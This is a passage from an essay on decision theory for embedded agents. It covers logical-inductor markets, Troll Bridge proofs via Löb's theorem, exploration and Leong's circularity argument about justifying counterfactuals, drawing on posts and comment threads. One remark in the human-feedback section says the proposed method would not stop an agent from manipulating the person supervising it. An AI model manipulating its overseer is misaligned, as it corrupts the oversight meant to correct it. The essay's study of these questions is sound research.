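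Demski replied that he had not proved that the physical hypothesis would persist. "I just tried to show that it wouldn't, and failed," he wrote, adding that it would be great if the commenter was right. In the market he imagined, a market maker sets the price at which purchases and sales balance. Shares pay out overnight at the next day's price, and traders who want to keep their position buy again. He saw no reason for the price of the untaken action to stay fixed, since the richest trader revises its valuation as soon as it learns what the agent did.

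The commenter then described traders who buy or sell fixed amounts over a wide range of prices. Among such traders, the price could stay still after all. The commenter conceded that adding other kinds of traders would spoil the example. But the result still seemed to depend on trading style as well as wealth, which is a worry because a trader's wealth is supposed to represent confidence in its beliefs. The exchange ended without a proof either way. The break-even figures above also assume that the physical trader controls the prices, so they illustrate Demski's fear but don't prove it.

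### Money that is never at risk

Refunds also have a weakness, which Garrabrant described in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). Suppose an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by comparing conditional expectations. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth and spends it all on two bets, that taking the five leads to $5 and that taking the ten leads to something worse. No other trader has enough money to move the prices, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bet on the five was accurate and the market refunds its bet on the ten, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

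Demski's *FixDT* (2023) calls this the futarchy hack, after a proposal to choose government policies using betting markets. Anyone rich enough to bet heavily that a policy would be a disaster can block its adoption and then get the whole stake back. Open bets can protect a false hypothesis even when the agent tries both actions, and refunded bets can protect one about an action the agent never tries.

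The two bills stand in for harder cases. A commenter on Garrabrant's essay pointed out that an inductor that respects simple logic and gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved would choose correctly between them. The difficulty arises when the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalize from experience. Another reader suggested giving extra money to traders who bet on every outcome, so that the market would never give any action too low a probability. The reply was that the rich trader would still lose nothing. It loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the action, and it isn't enough for the market to give the action some probability.

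The problem does not depend on giving the agent a list of actions. In *FixDT*, Demski considers agents whose motors respond directly to their beliefs, so that they act by settling on a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose that a robot's motor runs with exactly the probability that the robot assigns to its running. Any probability *p* is then self-fulfilling, and the robot could start the motor by becoming certain that it will start. Now suppose that the robot gives equal weight to this true account and to a false one, on which the motor would run with only half the probability assigned. Averaging the two gives

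½ · *p* + ½ · (*p*/2) = 0.75*p*,

and the only *p* that equals 0.75*p* is zero. The robot predicts that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both accounts predicted this, so the false one never loses any weight. Demski took such cases as grounds for pessimism about whether agents can learn what they control, though he stressed that he had not proved it impossible.

### Transparent boxes

An agent's starting beliefs can matter even more when the predictor is perfect and the boxes are transparent. Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the small box contains $100 and the large box contains either $1,000 or nothing. The predictor, Omega, first perfectly simulates the agent seeing two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, Omega fills both boxes for the real agent. Otherwise, Omega leaves the large box empty.

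An agent that learns through a logical inductor will see a full large box only on rounds when it is going to one-box. It never finds out what happens when it sees a full box and takes both, so its expectation for that action can be anything. This allows a designer to fix the agent's behaviour through the initial wealth of one trader:

- If a rich trader bets that taking both full boxes would be catastrophic, the agent one-boxes. Omega fills the large box, and the agent earns $1,000 a round.
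- If a rich trader bets that taking both would be wonderful, the simulated agent two-boxes. The real agent finds the large box empty, and can get only $100.

Neither trader ever risks its money, because the situation it bets on never arises. If the second agent occasionally acts at random, Omega will sometimes foresee a random one-boxing and fill the box. The agent sees a full box only on these rounds, so it becomes nearly certain that it one-boxes whenever it sees one, even though its code almost always returns "two-box" when given that observation. The inductor learns this mathematical fact, but the fact doesn't affect the expectation that the agent uses.

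The simulated agent did see a full box and take both, but Omega then shuts the simulation down, and that agent never reports what it saw.

### Trying actions on purpose

The obvious reply is to make the agent experiment, and Garrabrant considers an agent that takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever it believes. It would occasionally take the ten-dollar bill, the rich trader would lose its bets on those rounds, and the agent would eventually take the ten on all but a small fraction of rounds. Some experiments could do permanent harm, but Garrabrant thought the larger problem was that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it as an experiment than when the agent takes it because it looks best.

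His example keeps the two bills but adds a much larger bonus for being *predicted* to take the five. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, and neither can tell beforehand which rounds will be experiments. Suppose the bonus is $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent will take the five, and the agent departs from its habit once in 100 rounds.

- If it usually takes the five, the bonus is $99. The five brings $104 in all, and an experimental ten brings $109.
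- If it usually takes the ten, the bonus is $1. The ten brings $11 in all, and an experimental five brings $6.

Taking the ten earns $5 more in both cases, so the agent learns to take it and earns $11 a round, although the opposite habit would have earned it about $104. Each experiment correctly measured the value of an unforeseen departure from the agent's habit, but none measured the value of having a different habit. Garrabrant argues that agents of this kind will also learn to betray a partner who tries to imitate them, because a random betrayal benefits the agent before the partner learns to expect it.

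Randomized drug trials assign treatment by chance, which cuts the connection between a patient's circumstances and the treatment and leaves only what the treatment causes. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about whether an agent should count that kind of connection between its way of choosing and the contents of the box. An experiment that the predictor cannot foresee removes the connection, so its results favour two-boxing. If the predictor can foresee the experiment, the connection remains and the results favour one-boxing. Someone who recommends experiments must therefore still say which kind measures the value of a deliberate choice.

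If Omega can simulate the random choices too, experiments do not help with the transparent boxes. Whenever the agent would experiment by taking both boxes when both are full, Omega foresees it and leaves the large one empty. Another way to force experiments is to forbid any action the agent is nearly certain it will take. Facing two full boxes and a perfect predictor, the agent can be certain that it will one-box, so the rule makes it take both. Demski thought this a very odd reason to two-box.

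Experiments can also reinforce whatever the agent believed at the start. Demski imagines a troll that blows up a bridge only when an agent crosses it as an experiment. An agent that initially expects crossing to go well crosses because it wants to, and arrives safely. One that initially expects crossing to go badly crosses only to experiment, and the troll blows up the bridge every time, so both agents see their beliefs confirmed by plenty of data about crossing.

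Demski prefers to let the agent experiment when it judges the information worth the risk, but this also isn't enough, because the agent bases that judgment on the hypotheses it would be testing. In his repeated Newcomb's problem, an agent that mostly believes the physical hypothesis is confident that it will two-box. The two hypotheses agree about that action, so the agent has no reason to try one-boxing. Demski expects that any theorem about learning under the permissive theory will have to exclude problems like Newcomb's, where hypotheses make an action's payoff depend on which action the agent takes. Experiments alone can't distinguish such hypotheses. Under the permissive theory, an agent can at best discard the hypotheses that experience can refute and choose among the rest by how plausible they seem to it, which concedes a good part of the critics' charge.

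### Learning without a value for the other action

An agent might not need values for untaken actions at all. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that faces one decision after another and receives a reward for each choice. They leave the rewards of the other options undefined. A hypothesis in their theory recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent gives its own estimate of what it will earn. A rational agent must meet two conditions:

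1. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total of (reward − promise) over these tests falls without limit.

For the two bills, consider the hypothesis "take the ten, and you will get $10". If an agent takes the five and expects $5, the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects every day, so the agent must keep testing it. Each test pays exactly the promised $10, so the total stays at zero. The agent therefore may not keep rejecting the hypothesis, and from some day onwards its estimate must be at least $10. By the first condition, it must then earn $10 on average, which it can do only by taking the ten nearly every day. A rich trader can't protect a false belief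 here, because a hypothesis gains nothing from predictions about actions that the agent avoids.

The same reasoning applies to the repeated Newcomb's problem if the predictor foresees the tests. The agent gets only $1 whenever it tests "two-box for $11", while "one-box for $10" always pays the full $10. The agent ends up one-boxing almost all the time, without ever considering what the other choice would have paid.

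Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss an offer in which one option pays ½ for certain and the other would pay 1, but only if the agent turns it down. An agent that takes the certain ½ might think it has missed a reward of 1. Their theory disregards that reward because no agent could ever collect it. The hypothesis that recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of ½ is always correct, so the agent learns to take that option.

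This is the strongest evidence against the charge that learning presupposes counterfactuals. In *FixDT*, Demski calls the approach perhaps the best remedy for the problem of untaken actions. The approach works because the agent never abandons a promising option for good, so it doesn't help with a choice that comes up only once. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider only agents that maximize the present reward and ignore how a choice affects later decisions. If a predictor fills the box according to the agent's usual habit and can't foresee tests, an agent that usually two-boxes will test "one-box for $10", find the box empty, and be entitled to reject it. So an agent can learn to act well without a notion of counterfactuals, but what it learns to do still depends on whether its tests resemble its ordinary choices.

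### The agent's own code as data

Demski was once pessimistic about learning counterfactuals because agents seemed, almost by definition, to have no data about them. The transparent boxes led him to argue in *CDT=EDT=UDT* that they do have some. An agent can run its own code on an observation it hasn't made, such as "the large box is full", and see which action the code returns. If Omega has already responded to that action, the agent can observe the action's effects.

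The agent that two-boxes on seeing a full box, except on 1 round in 100 when a pseudorandom rule makes it one-box, can work out after each round what its code would have done with a full box in view. On 99 rounds out of 100, its code would have two-boxed, and it found the large box empty and could get only $100. On the remaining round, its code would have one-boxed, and it got $1,000. With enough rounds, the agent could learn that Omega leaves the large box empty whenever the agent's code would take both boxes on seeing it full.

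The first step relies only on what a program would return for an input it never receives, and even Taylor accepted that there is a fact about this. The second step requires something in the world that reacts to what the agent would do. Omega reacts in this way, but nothing reacts to a robot's unused disposition to take a ten-dollar bill. If the robot simulates itself at the table, it will learn only that it takes the five-dollar bill.

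These data also don't directly settle the agent's decision. The agent has learned that having code that takes both full boxes is associated with earning $100. But if it really faced two full boxes and took both, it would leave with $1,100. To apply what it learned, it has to choose as though its choice also determined what its code does in the simulation. Demski suggests that the agent could do this by remaining unsure whether it is the real agent or the simulated one, in which case a full box it sees might not be real. But a logical inductor treats whatever it observes as true and has no natural way to doubt it.

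Demski had not managed to combine the two kinds of data into a working algorithm. In a note now at the top of the essay, he says he no longer endorses its direction, although he still endorses most of its specific observations and would be excited if someone made the idea work.

### Feedback from people

His 2021 essay mentions another source of data, a person who tells the agent when its counterfactuals look wrong. Eisenstat had proved a theorem about when agents will approve of successors that reason as they do, and the theorem requires feedback on counterfactuals. An agent can't get this feedback on its own, but a human supervisor might provide it. The supervisor could concentrate on expectations that seemed badly mistaken, such as a robot's belief that a ten-dollar bill is worth nothing. A supervisor who knew which actions were irreversibly harmful could also warn the agent before it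 tried them.

Demski says people are not very good at scoring outcomes numerically and are worse at judging everything that may follow from a situation. He finds it interesting but unrealistic to have people supply better and better bounds on expected utility, for instance by pointing out that some choice would destroy a future benefit. Approving or disapproving of actions is easier, but it leaves the agent less room to use its own decision theory and model of the world. He suggests modelling the supervisor as a logical inductor, whose judgments may be terrible at first and improve with thought. He assumes the feedback is uncorrupted, and he doesn't expect the method to stop an agent from manipulating the person who gives it.

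Feedback of this kind would fix the robot's mistake at the table, because every supervisor knows what a ten-dollar bill is worth. In Newcomb's problem, supervisors who favour CDT and those who favour EDT would correct the agent in opposite directions. The agent would learn its counterfactuals from someone who already had them, which critics of subjectivism say is the only way it could learn them.

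## Whether a permissive theory can rule out bad counterfactuals

A supervisor can tell a robot that it is wrong about the ten-dollar bill, but the permissive theory can't rule out the robot's belief while the robot keeps taking the five, because the theory's basic axiom tests a counterfactual only when the agent takes the action in question. Troll Bridge is a good test of whether a theory that leaves counterfactuals to the agent can do better, because refusing to cross a safe bridge seems to be a mistake, while people still argue about whether two-boxing is one.

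### The proof that keeps the agent off the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Eisenstat, describes an agent that searches for proofs that an action leads to a utility of 10 (a safe crossing), 0 (staying put) or −10 (an explosion). The agent takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, and stays put if it can prove nothing. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

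1. Suppose that P has a proof, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing leads to 10, or that crossing leads to 0.
3. Nobody can get −10 and another amount at once, so arithmetic now proves that the agent does not cross.
4. An "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part is true, so arithmetic also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
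5. The agent crosses whenever that sentence has a proof. Arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves that the agent crosses.
6. Arithmetic has now proved that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is inconsistent, which is the troll's condition for blowing up the bridge, so the agent gets −10.
7. A proof of P would therefore guarantee the truth of P. Arithmetic can follow this whole argument, so it proves □P → P.
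8. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P.
9. The agent finds the proof. It can also prove that staying put leads to 0, so it stays put.

Demski's post skips steps 3 to 5, which readers worked out in the comments. One reader also noticed that the post applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which isn't valid in general. The order of the steps above avoids this error, and Demski uses the same order for other kinds of agents.

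A reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* thought the puzzle was ill-posed because it supposes things that can't happen if arithmetic is consistent. Demski replied that we can suppose anything we like in logic. An absurd conclusion is normally harmless because it holds only within the supposition that produced it, but here, by Löb's theorem, it has effects outside that supposition.

### Is staying put a mistake?

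An agent that acts only on proofs can be excused for not crossing the bridge, since it cannot prove that its own arithmetic is consistent. Demski objects to its reason for not crossing, which is that it is certain crossing would lead to an explosion, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. It ought to be unsure what would happen.

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't have that excuse. To prevent the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, Demski gives this agent a "chicken rule", which makes it take any action it is certain it won't take. Otherwise the agent maximizes expected utility and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross.

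Suppose this agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Staying put is worth 0, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and then the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to disaster would again guarantee that it does, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it, and it stays put. It would give up the 10 from a safe crossing even to avoid losing a millionth of a unit. According to Demski, an agent that uses a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop.

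Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the reasoning was sane. One pointed out that an agent that acts only on proofs would have to prove its own consistency before crossing, and that only an inconsistent system can do that. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so the plan would fail.

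Demski conceded that a risky-looking move can be a real sign of bad play to come. He still objected to the circular case, in which the move looks bad only because the player expects to play badly after making it. He could see an argument that the proof-based agent was being sensible, but he thought the probabilistic agent's reasoning was "absolutely circular", because that agent could cross as a calculated risk and had no independent evidence against crossing.

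Another commenter suggested that the agent was using an onlooker's counterfactuals. An onlooker who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent should not use this inference to decide whether to cross. Demski agreed. The suggestion fits subjectivism, which can allow the onlooker and the agent to hold different counterfactuals about the same step. But it also implies that some counterfactuals are wrong for the agent, and a theory should provide a way to identify them.

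### Separating counterfactuals from proofs

Subjectivists escape the argument by rejecting step 2. An agent with free-standing counterfactuals may cross because crossing looks good to it, regardless of what it has proved, so the argument can't reach step 6. The agent therefore never finds the proof of P that would make its conditional expectation differ from its counterfactual one. After a hundred safe crossings, both expectations are 10, so a bookie has no gap to exploit.

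A commenter on *Troll Bridge* was alarmed by an agent that would keep a belief after proving it wrong, and doubted that such an agent could be trusted with other decisions. Demski replied that this was "precisely the sacrifice" he was making. He said any solution would need something like it, because an agent that adjusts its expectations to fit every proof will not cross the bridge. He also denied that the proof would show the belief to be wrong about reality, since an agent that has often crossed safely has good evidence for it.

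The commenter preferred an agent that stops thinking when further thought looks harmful. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop early, and early thoughts are often poor. And if the agent wrongly judged a line of thought harmful, he said, it would never find out.

### A troll that tests the counterfactuals

The most probing reply to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* came from the reader who had asked how the counterfactual part of the agent was supposed to think. If the agent gets its counterfactuals from some system of reasoning, X, then a troll that tests arithmetic no longer causes trouble, because the agent's crossing reveals nothing about arithmetic. The reader therefore proposed a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and X is inconsistent.

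1. Suppose X proves that crossing would lead to −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent acts on what X proves, so X must also have proved that crossing would lead to 10 or to 0.
3. X has contradicted itself, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. A proof in X that crossing would lead to −10 would therefore guarantee that it did.
5. If X can follow this argument, and Löb's theorem holds for X, then X proves that crossing would lead to −10.
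6. The agent stays put.

Keeping X apart from arithmetic doesn't help, because the agent acts on X's conclusions and reasoning in X can use that fact. The reader thought that counterfactual reasoning should include whatever we can infer from a supposition, and couldn't see which ordinary rule of inference would fail there. If some rule did fail, the agent could use a logic without that rule for everything, instead of using two systems. The problem remains even if X isn't a system of proofs, because anything that came to work enough like logic would have something like inconsistency, and a troll could test for that.

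Demski argued in his defence that X could be extremely weak, since logical counterfactuals may violate logic anyway. He compared X to a version of logical induction with no built-in logic, which seems to escape the troll, though the troll would catch it if it came to believe strongly in something like arithmetic. His own proposal could fail in the same way if the wrong traders started out rich.

A weak X also hampers everyday decisions. If an agent knows that there is food on the far bank and that crossing would take it there, it should be able to conclude that crossing would take it to the food. An agent with a weak X would have to learn such patterns from experience, and the more of them it learned, the more its counterfactual reasoning would resemble the logic that the troll exploits.

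Demski could dismiss the new troll as unfair if it failed either of his two tests for a proper Troll Bridge. The problem must stop the agent from crossing whatever its initial beliefs, and there must be a sense in which the agent could simply cross safely. A troll that punishes everyone who has no record of safe crossings fails the second test, because no agent can ever build one. The troll that tests X seems to pass both. It stops every agent whose X is strong enough for the proof, and such an agent could cross safely if it ignored the argument.

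*Musings on Exploration* suggests that almost any agent plausibly fails some version of the puzzle, and concludes that it is a poor argument against choosing by conditional expectations and occasional experiments. *Troll Bridge* also allows that the puzzle may be too hard. If so, subjectivists would be excused for failing the new test, but Demski's case for keeping counterfactuals separate from conditional expectations would also be weaker, because it rests largely on Troll Bridge.

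### Permission to cross

Demski's theory permits crossing but doesn't require it. He said that if the reasoning against crossing was really irrational, he ought to be able to state rules for counterfactuals that exclude it. He added, "I don't have any proposal for that."

The permissive theory accepts both an optimist and a pessimist that have never seen the bridge. The optimist believes crossing would bring 10, so it crosses and gets 10. The pessimist believes crossing would bring −10, so it doesn't cross and gets nothing. The reader noticed that the pessimist isn't mistaken, at least from an onlooker's point of view. Given its code and beliefs, it would cross only if its reasoning had gone wrong, and in that case the troll would blow up the bridge.

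The further constraints Demski wanted don't rule out the pessimist. Its conditional expectation for crossing may also be −10, in which case its two expectations agree and the Dutch book doesn't apply. Demski expected agents to experiment when their two expectations kept differing, but this pessimist's don't. It can stay on its own side forever without breaking any rule he has proposed.

The theory does better with an agent that has experience. Demski said that an agent's expectation for crossing should eventually match its record, and that expecting −10 would be irrational for an agent that had often crossed in similar circumstances without being blown up. If he could turn this into a theorem, the theory would imply that an agent is irrational if it crosses safely for a long time and then stops crossing because of a proof. The theory would then rule out a bad counterfactual that ordinary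 EDT can't.

So subjectivists have done more than rename the problem. An EDT agent doesn't cross the bridge, whatever it believed at first, but an agent with free-standing counterfactuals may cross, and a finished theory might require it to keep crossing. Subjectivists can't yet criticize an agent that never starts crossing, though, and as the reader put it, "A CDT is only worth as much as its method of generating counterfactuals."

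### Contracts that ignore proofs

Demski's refundable contracts were an attempt at such a method. One such contract pays $1 if the agent crosses and gets 10, and refunds the buyer if the agent stays put. Traders can normally build it from a bet on "the agent crosses and gets 10" and a hedge on "the agent stays put", so if crossing is proved to lead to disaster, the bet becomes worthless and the contract's price falls to zero.

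Demski would sell the two bets only as an inseparable pair. Suppose the pair trades at 90 cents when a proof of disaster appears. A trader can sell it at that price, but must return the 90 cents if the agent doesn't cross. The trader profits only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. Traders can no longer profit from the proof alone, so it needn't move the price.

This has some basis in principle, because the contracts judge a belief about an action by what happens when the agent takes it, which is also the reason to refund bets in the repeated Newcomb's problem. But they treat all proofs alike. If an agent proves from its own weight and the strength of the planks that an ordinary bridge will collapse, the value of crossing should fall at once.

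Demski expected the market to learn that proofs about actions are usually a good guide, but to make an exception for a bridge that has never blown up. An agent on its first visit has no past crossings to justify an exception. If it has learned to trust proofs in general, a proof of disaster will keep it off the bridge, and Löb's theorem may then supply that proof. If it hasn't, it may cross even when the planks are rotten.

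The contracts also have a technical drawback. The market refunds every bet on an action that the agent is certain not to take, so those bets can't give the action a reliable value. Demski therefore thought he would probably still need the chicken rule, which had made the probabilistic agent vulnerable. He didn't consider this fatal, since an agent that crossed might have done so either because of the rule or because the contract's price was high, and a high price is a good reason to cross.

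### Limiting what a trader can bet

An older proposal, *Passing Troll Bridge*, gets an agent across the bridge by changing the market in another way. In its version of the puzzle, crossing is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and an explosion 0, and the troll acts only when the agent crosses as a random experiment. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof of disaster would let traders profit without risk by betting on disaster. Some trader would bet enormously, the price would rise, and the agent would stop crossing except as an experiment. This provides the link between a proof of disaster and disaster itself that Löb's theorem requires.

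The proposal breaks the link by limiting how many shares a trader can buy or sell in a day. The designer also gives one trader, the "enforcer", a large fortune. The enforcer starts buying shares in a successful crossing when their price falls below 51 cents, and is ready to spend everything by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. While its money lasts, crossing looks better than the 0.5 from staying put, whatever anyone has proved. The agent crosses, the bridge usually holds, and traders who bet against the enforcer lose money on average.

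The argument depends on an unproved conjecture that a gambler with poor odds will almost certainly never catch up with a much richer opponent. It also assumes that news of explosions doesn't reach the market before news of safe crossings. The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor, because a trader whose bets grow fast enough can exploit it, although the proposal gives an argument that all the theorems about logical inductors still hold. According to the proposal, this approach is "horribly hacky" and the true solution probably won't need random experiments.

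Demski objected that a looser connection to logic was unprincipled. Tightening it would normally improve the market's beliefs by removing easy profits, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse. He knew of no rule about good beliefs that would recommend a looser connection in just this case.

The limit could also protect bad counterfactuals. *Passing Troll Bridge* mentions a trader who bets heavily that anyone who takes the ten-dollar bill will be mauled by wolves. In an ordinary inductor, a proof that taking the bill yields $10 allows other traders to overwhelm this bet. With a limit on their trades, a rich enough trader betting on wolves could hold out against the proof, as the enforcer does.

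Work since 2021 has not settled the matter. One reader of Demski's essay described a theory of logical counterfactuals under which an agent would cross the bridge and escape the Dutch book, and offered to write it up, but said it had no account of learning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which expected-utility maximizers keep their properties over time, a related but different question. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the rule Demski lacked, which would make refusing to cross irrational.

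### Choosing the starting beliefs

The enforcer works because its designer knew that crossing was a good idea and gave the money to a trader who would bet on it. The reader of *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* was similarly suspicious of Demski's whole approach, and asked why he thought there were right starting beliefs to find. The reader argued that a good learner should pick up the inferences people consider good, so it will accept the Troll Bridge proof unless people can find a mistake in it. If they can, they can build the correction into the agent, which then doesn't need to learn it.

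Demski thought the agent goes wrong when it moves from "it is not the case that I cross and get 10" to "I would not get 10 if I crossed". The reader answered that this merely restated the proposal to separate counterfactuals from proofs, and that the argument about X used counterfactuals throughout.

Demski also pointed out that an agent could start out confident that crossing brings 10. Experience would confirm this belief, and the agent would not be deluded in holding it. The reader accepted that this showed crossing can be rational, but objected that it left out the confusing part of the problem by putting the answer straight into the agent's beliefs.

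The reader is right about this example. Starting beliefs matter less in ordinary probability theory, because people who disagree about a coin can watch the same tosses. But only the optimist ever crosses, so the optimist and the pessimist see different things, and experience won't bring them together.

A designer could instead make the agent hopeful about everything it hasn't tried. This takes no special knowledge of trolls and would get the agent across the bridge, but it would also send the agent onto bridges that really are unsafe. To decide how hopeful the agent should be, the designer has to ask how more and less hopeful agents would fare, which is itself a counterfactual question.

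## Whether the circularity is harmless

Designers who compare hopeful agents with cautious ones have to imagine how each kind would fare, and they can only do so using counterfactuals they already hold. Leong argued in 2021 that every justification of counterfactuals ends up in this position. His prize was open to both attacks on this claim and defences of it. We reject crazy counterfactuals because we expect agents to do better without them. But to judge what is better, we have to compare worlds, at most one of which is actual, so we first need a set W of worlds that we count as possible. Choosing a sensible W again requires us to ask which agents would do better.

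Leong thinks measuring each agent against a fixed standard would not help, because anyone who sets a standard has to imagine a world different from the actual one.

He concluded that an agent that starts from W will nearly always approve of agents that start from W. Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Omar, are choosing a program to play Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. When Ruth imagines swapping one program for another, she holds the contents of the big box fixed. She thinks it is as likely to be full as empty, so she values the one-boxing program at $5 and the two-boxing program at $6. When Omar imagines the swap, he lets the prediction change with the program. The predictor is right 99 times in 100, so he values the one-boxing program at $9.90 and the two-boxing program at $1.10. However carefully they repeat the comparison, each will keep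 choosing the program that shares their own counterfactuals.

Including every possible world in W would not guarantee that Ruth and Omar agree about which worlds to compare when they swap the programs. One reader of Leong's essay thought the trouble with a crazy W came from the worlds it left out, which is why we might include them all.

Another reader denied that agents must endorse their own W. This reader argued that an agent knows it is not omniscient, so it should defer to anyone who knows more about what is possible, as people defer to experts. An agent should defer in this way if, for example, someone else knows that the planks of a bridge are rotten. But Ruth and Omar know the same facts about the boxes and the predictor, and an expert could tell them only what they already agree on.

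Leong also distinguished the claim that people need counterfactuals to *justify* using counterfactuals from the claim that they need counterfactuals to *understand* what a counterfactual is. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that an outsider could learn the concept. Leong's circle can be compared with the one in induction, which is the best-known circle in the theory of justification. It can also be compared with a circle in the meaning of a concept, which philosophers of causation have argued about for decades.

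### Keeping score between decision theories

Martín Soto made the point about justification most briefly, in a comment on the essay that won Leong's prize. He wrote that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another is already "decision-theory complete". The phrase adapts a term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Soto meant that anyone who could say how to measure performance would already have settled which theory to follow.

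In Newcomb's problem, everyone agrees that one-boxers leave with about $9.90 on average and two-boxers with about $1.10. A follower of EDT takes these averages as the score. A follower of CDT asks what each agent would have earned by making the other choice with the same money in the boxes, and by that measure every one-boxer gave up a dollar.

Everyone accepts the rule against choosing an option that is certain to be worse than another, and Dutch books depend on a rule like this. But relying on it doesn't avoid the dispute, because to apply it one must first decide what stays the same when the action changes. Clifton and a co-author argue that such pragmatic principles give little guidance on what to do. In Newcomb's problem, what the rule forbids depends on how one describes the possibilities. If they are "the box is full" and "the box is empty", two-boxing pays a dollar more in both, so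 the rule forbids one-boxing. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $10 or nothing and two-boxing pays $1 or $11. Neither is better in both cases, so the rule forbids nothing.

Having a machine do the scoring would still require the same decision. *Splitting Decision Theories* considers an AI that would look for problems on which two theories disagree and rank the theories by how well agents do on them. A commenter pointed out that it is hard to specify how to compare the agents without specifying a decision theory.

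The choice of test problems matters as much as the scoring. Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) gives a recipe for constructing a problem case against any decision theory, which seems to show that every theory does worse than some rival on some problem. A crude example is a billionaire who pays everyone except the followers of one theory. The natural reply is that those followers faced a different problem from everyone else, so the comparison is unfair. Skalse takes this reply seriously but warns that it also affects older cases, including Newcomb's problem. A defender of CDT can say that the one-boxer and the two-boxer faced different problems too, since the box was full for the one-boxer and empty for the two-boxer.

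We also need counterfactuals to say which options an agent has. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* gives the example of someone who has fallen from the top of the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" recommends floating gently to the ground. Everyone would prefer to float, but the theory deserves no credit for recommending it, because floating was never an option. To exclude it, we have to say what the falling person could do, which is a counterfactual matter.

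Soto's conclusion that arguments from performance are circular or trivial is too strong where the rival measures agree. Ruth and Omar score the two bills in the same way, so both can say that a robot does badly if it always takes the five. Only the robot's own measure, on which the ten is worth nothing, differs. An argument from performance can therefore persuade people whose counterfactuals mostly agree, but not the robot.

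### Evolution and the designer's choice

The prize-winning essay, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, by a LessWrong member who writes as tailcalled, tries to shrink the circle. It begins with physics. The basic laws work almost equally well in both directions of time, so one could imagine that the universe's final state fixed everything before it. But the universe started out highly ordered and has been getting more disordered. Very few disordered final states lead back to an ordered beginning, so it would be an enormous coincidence if the final state had come first. Tailcalled concludes that causes are real and run forwards, even though people made up counterfactuals as a way of asking questions about them. (A commenter objected that the argument leans on strict determinism. Tailcalled agreed that this was the likeliest loophole.)

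Next comes a designer who is about to switch on an AI. Treat the future as a function f(code) of the program the designer installs. Take two programs that behave identically except that code2 follows CDT in some decisions where code1 does not. CDT picks the action that leads to the highest expected utility, so in those decisions code2 does better. The designer should therefore install code2, and by repeating the argument should prefer a program that acts as CDT recommends everywhere. The argument needs three assumptions:

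- The program affects the world only through its outputs. If its code is also on a public website, other people can read it and predict what it will do, and CDT then fails in the ways that Newcomb's problem illustrates.
- The program has unlimited computing power, since nothing else could follow CDT exactly.
- The designer cares only about the consequences of installing the program.

Tailcalled says all three are unrealistic and expects that relaxing them would lead to some variant of CDT. Tailcalled also notes that the proof concerns only what the program does, so a program that used a different theory but always gave the same answers would also pass.

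The proof derives a large family of counterfactuals from a small one, which is a real gain but more modest than justifying counterfactuals from nothing. The function f already consists of counterfactuals, because it gives an outcome for every program, including those the designer will never install. Tailcalled says as much, writing that a designer who accepts some counterfactuals about which program to install must also accept many more about what the program should do. But the small family still needs a separate justification, and the assumption about outputs rules out the situation in which Ruth and Omar disagree.

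Tailcalled appeals to evolution, which needs no counterfactuals because it actually produces the alternatives. Organisms are born with slightly different DNA, and some leave more descendants than others. One can then replace the claim that agents do better if they reason causally with the claim that agents who reason causally have multiplied. The new claim only describes what happened, and it holds whether causal reasoning helped those agents or merely accompanied something else that did. Yet tailcalled, "as a causally oriented agent", finds it more enlightening to say that the reasoning helped, and admits that "perhaps here Chris_Leong's circularity sneaks back a bit".

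The smoking lesion shows why that admission matters. Suppose the lesion is hereditary and kills people before they have children. Over the generations, the lesion will become rarer, and so will the love of smoking it causes. Non-smokers will multiply, although smoking never hurt anyone. Someone who concluded from this record that abstaining is good for you would be making what followers of CDT regard as EDT's mistake. To tell whether abstaining helped or merely accompanied the absence of the lesion, one has to ask how the same people would have done if they had smoked without having the lesion.

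Selection also doesn't inherently favor CDT. If predictors had been reading DNA and filling boxes with food for millions of years, one-boxers would have eaten better and left more descendants. Evolution explains why causal reasoning feels natural to creatures whose ancestors met no such predictors, but a designer can't use that explanation to decide which counterfactuals to give a program that will meet such predictors. Extrapolating from ancestral environments to new ones relies on induction.

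### Rules that support themselves

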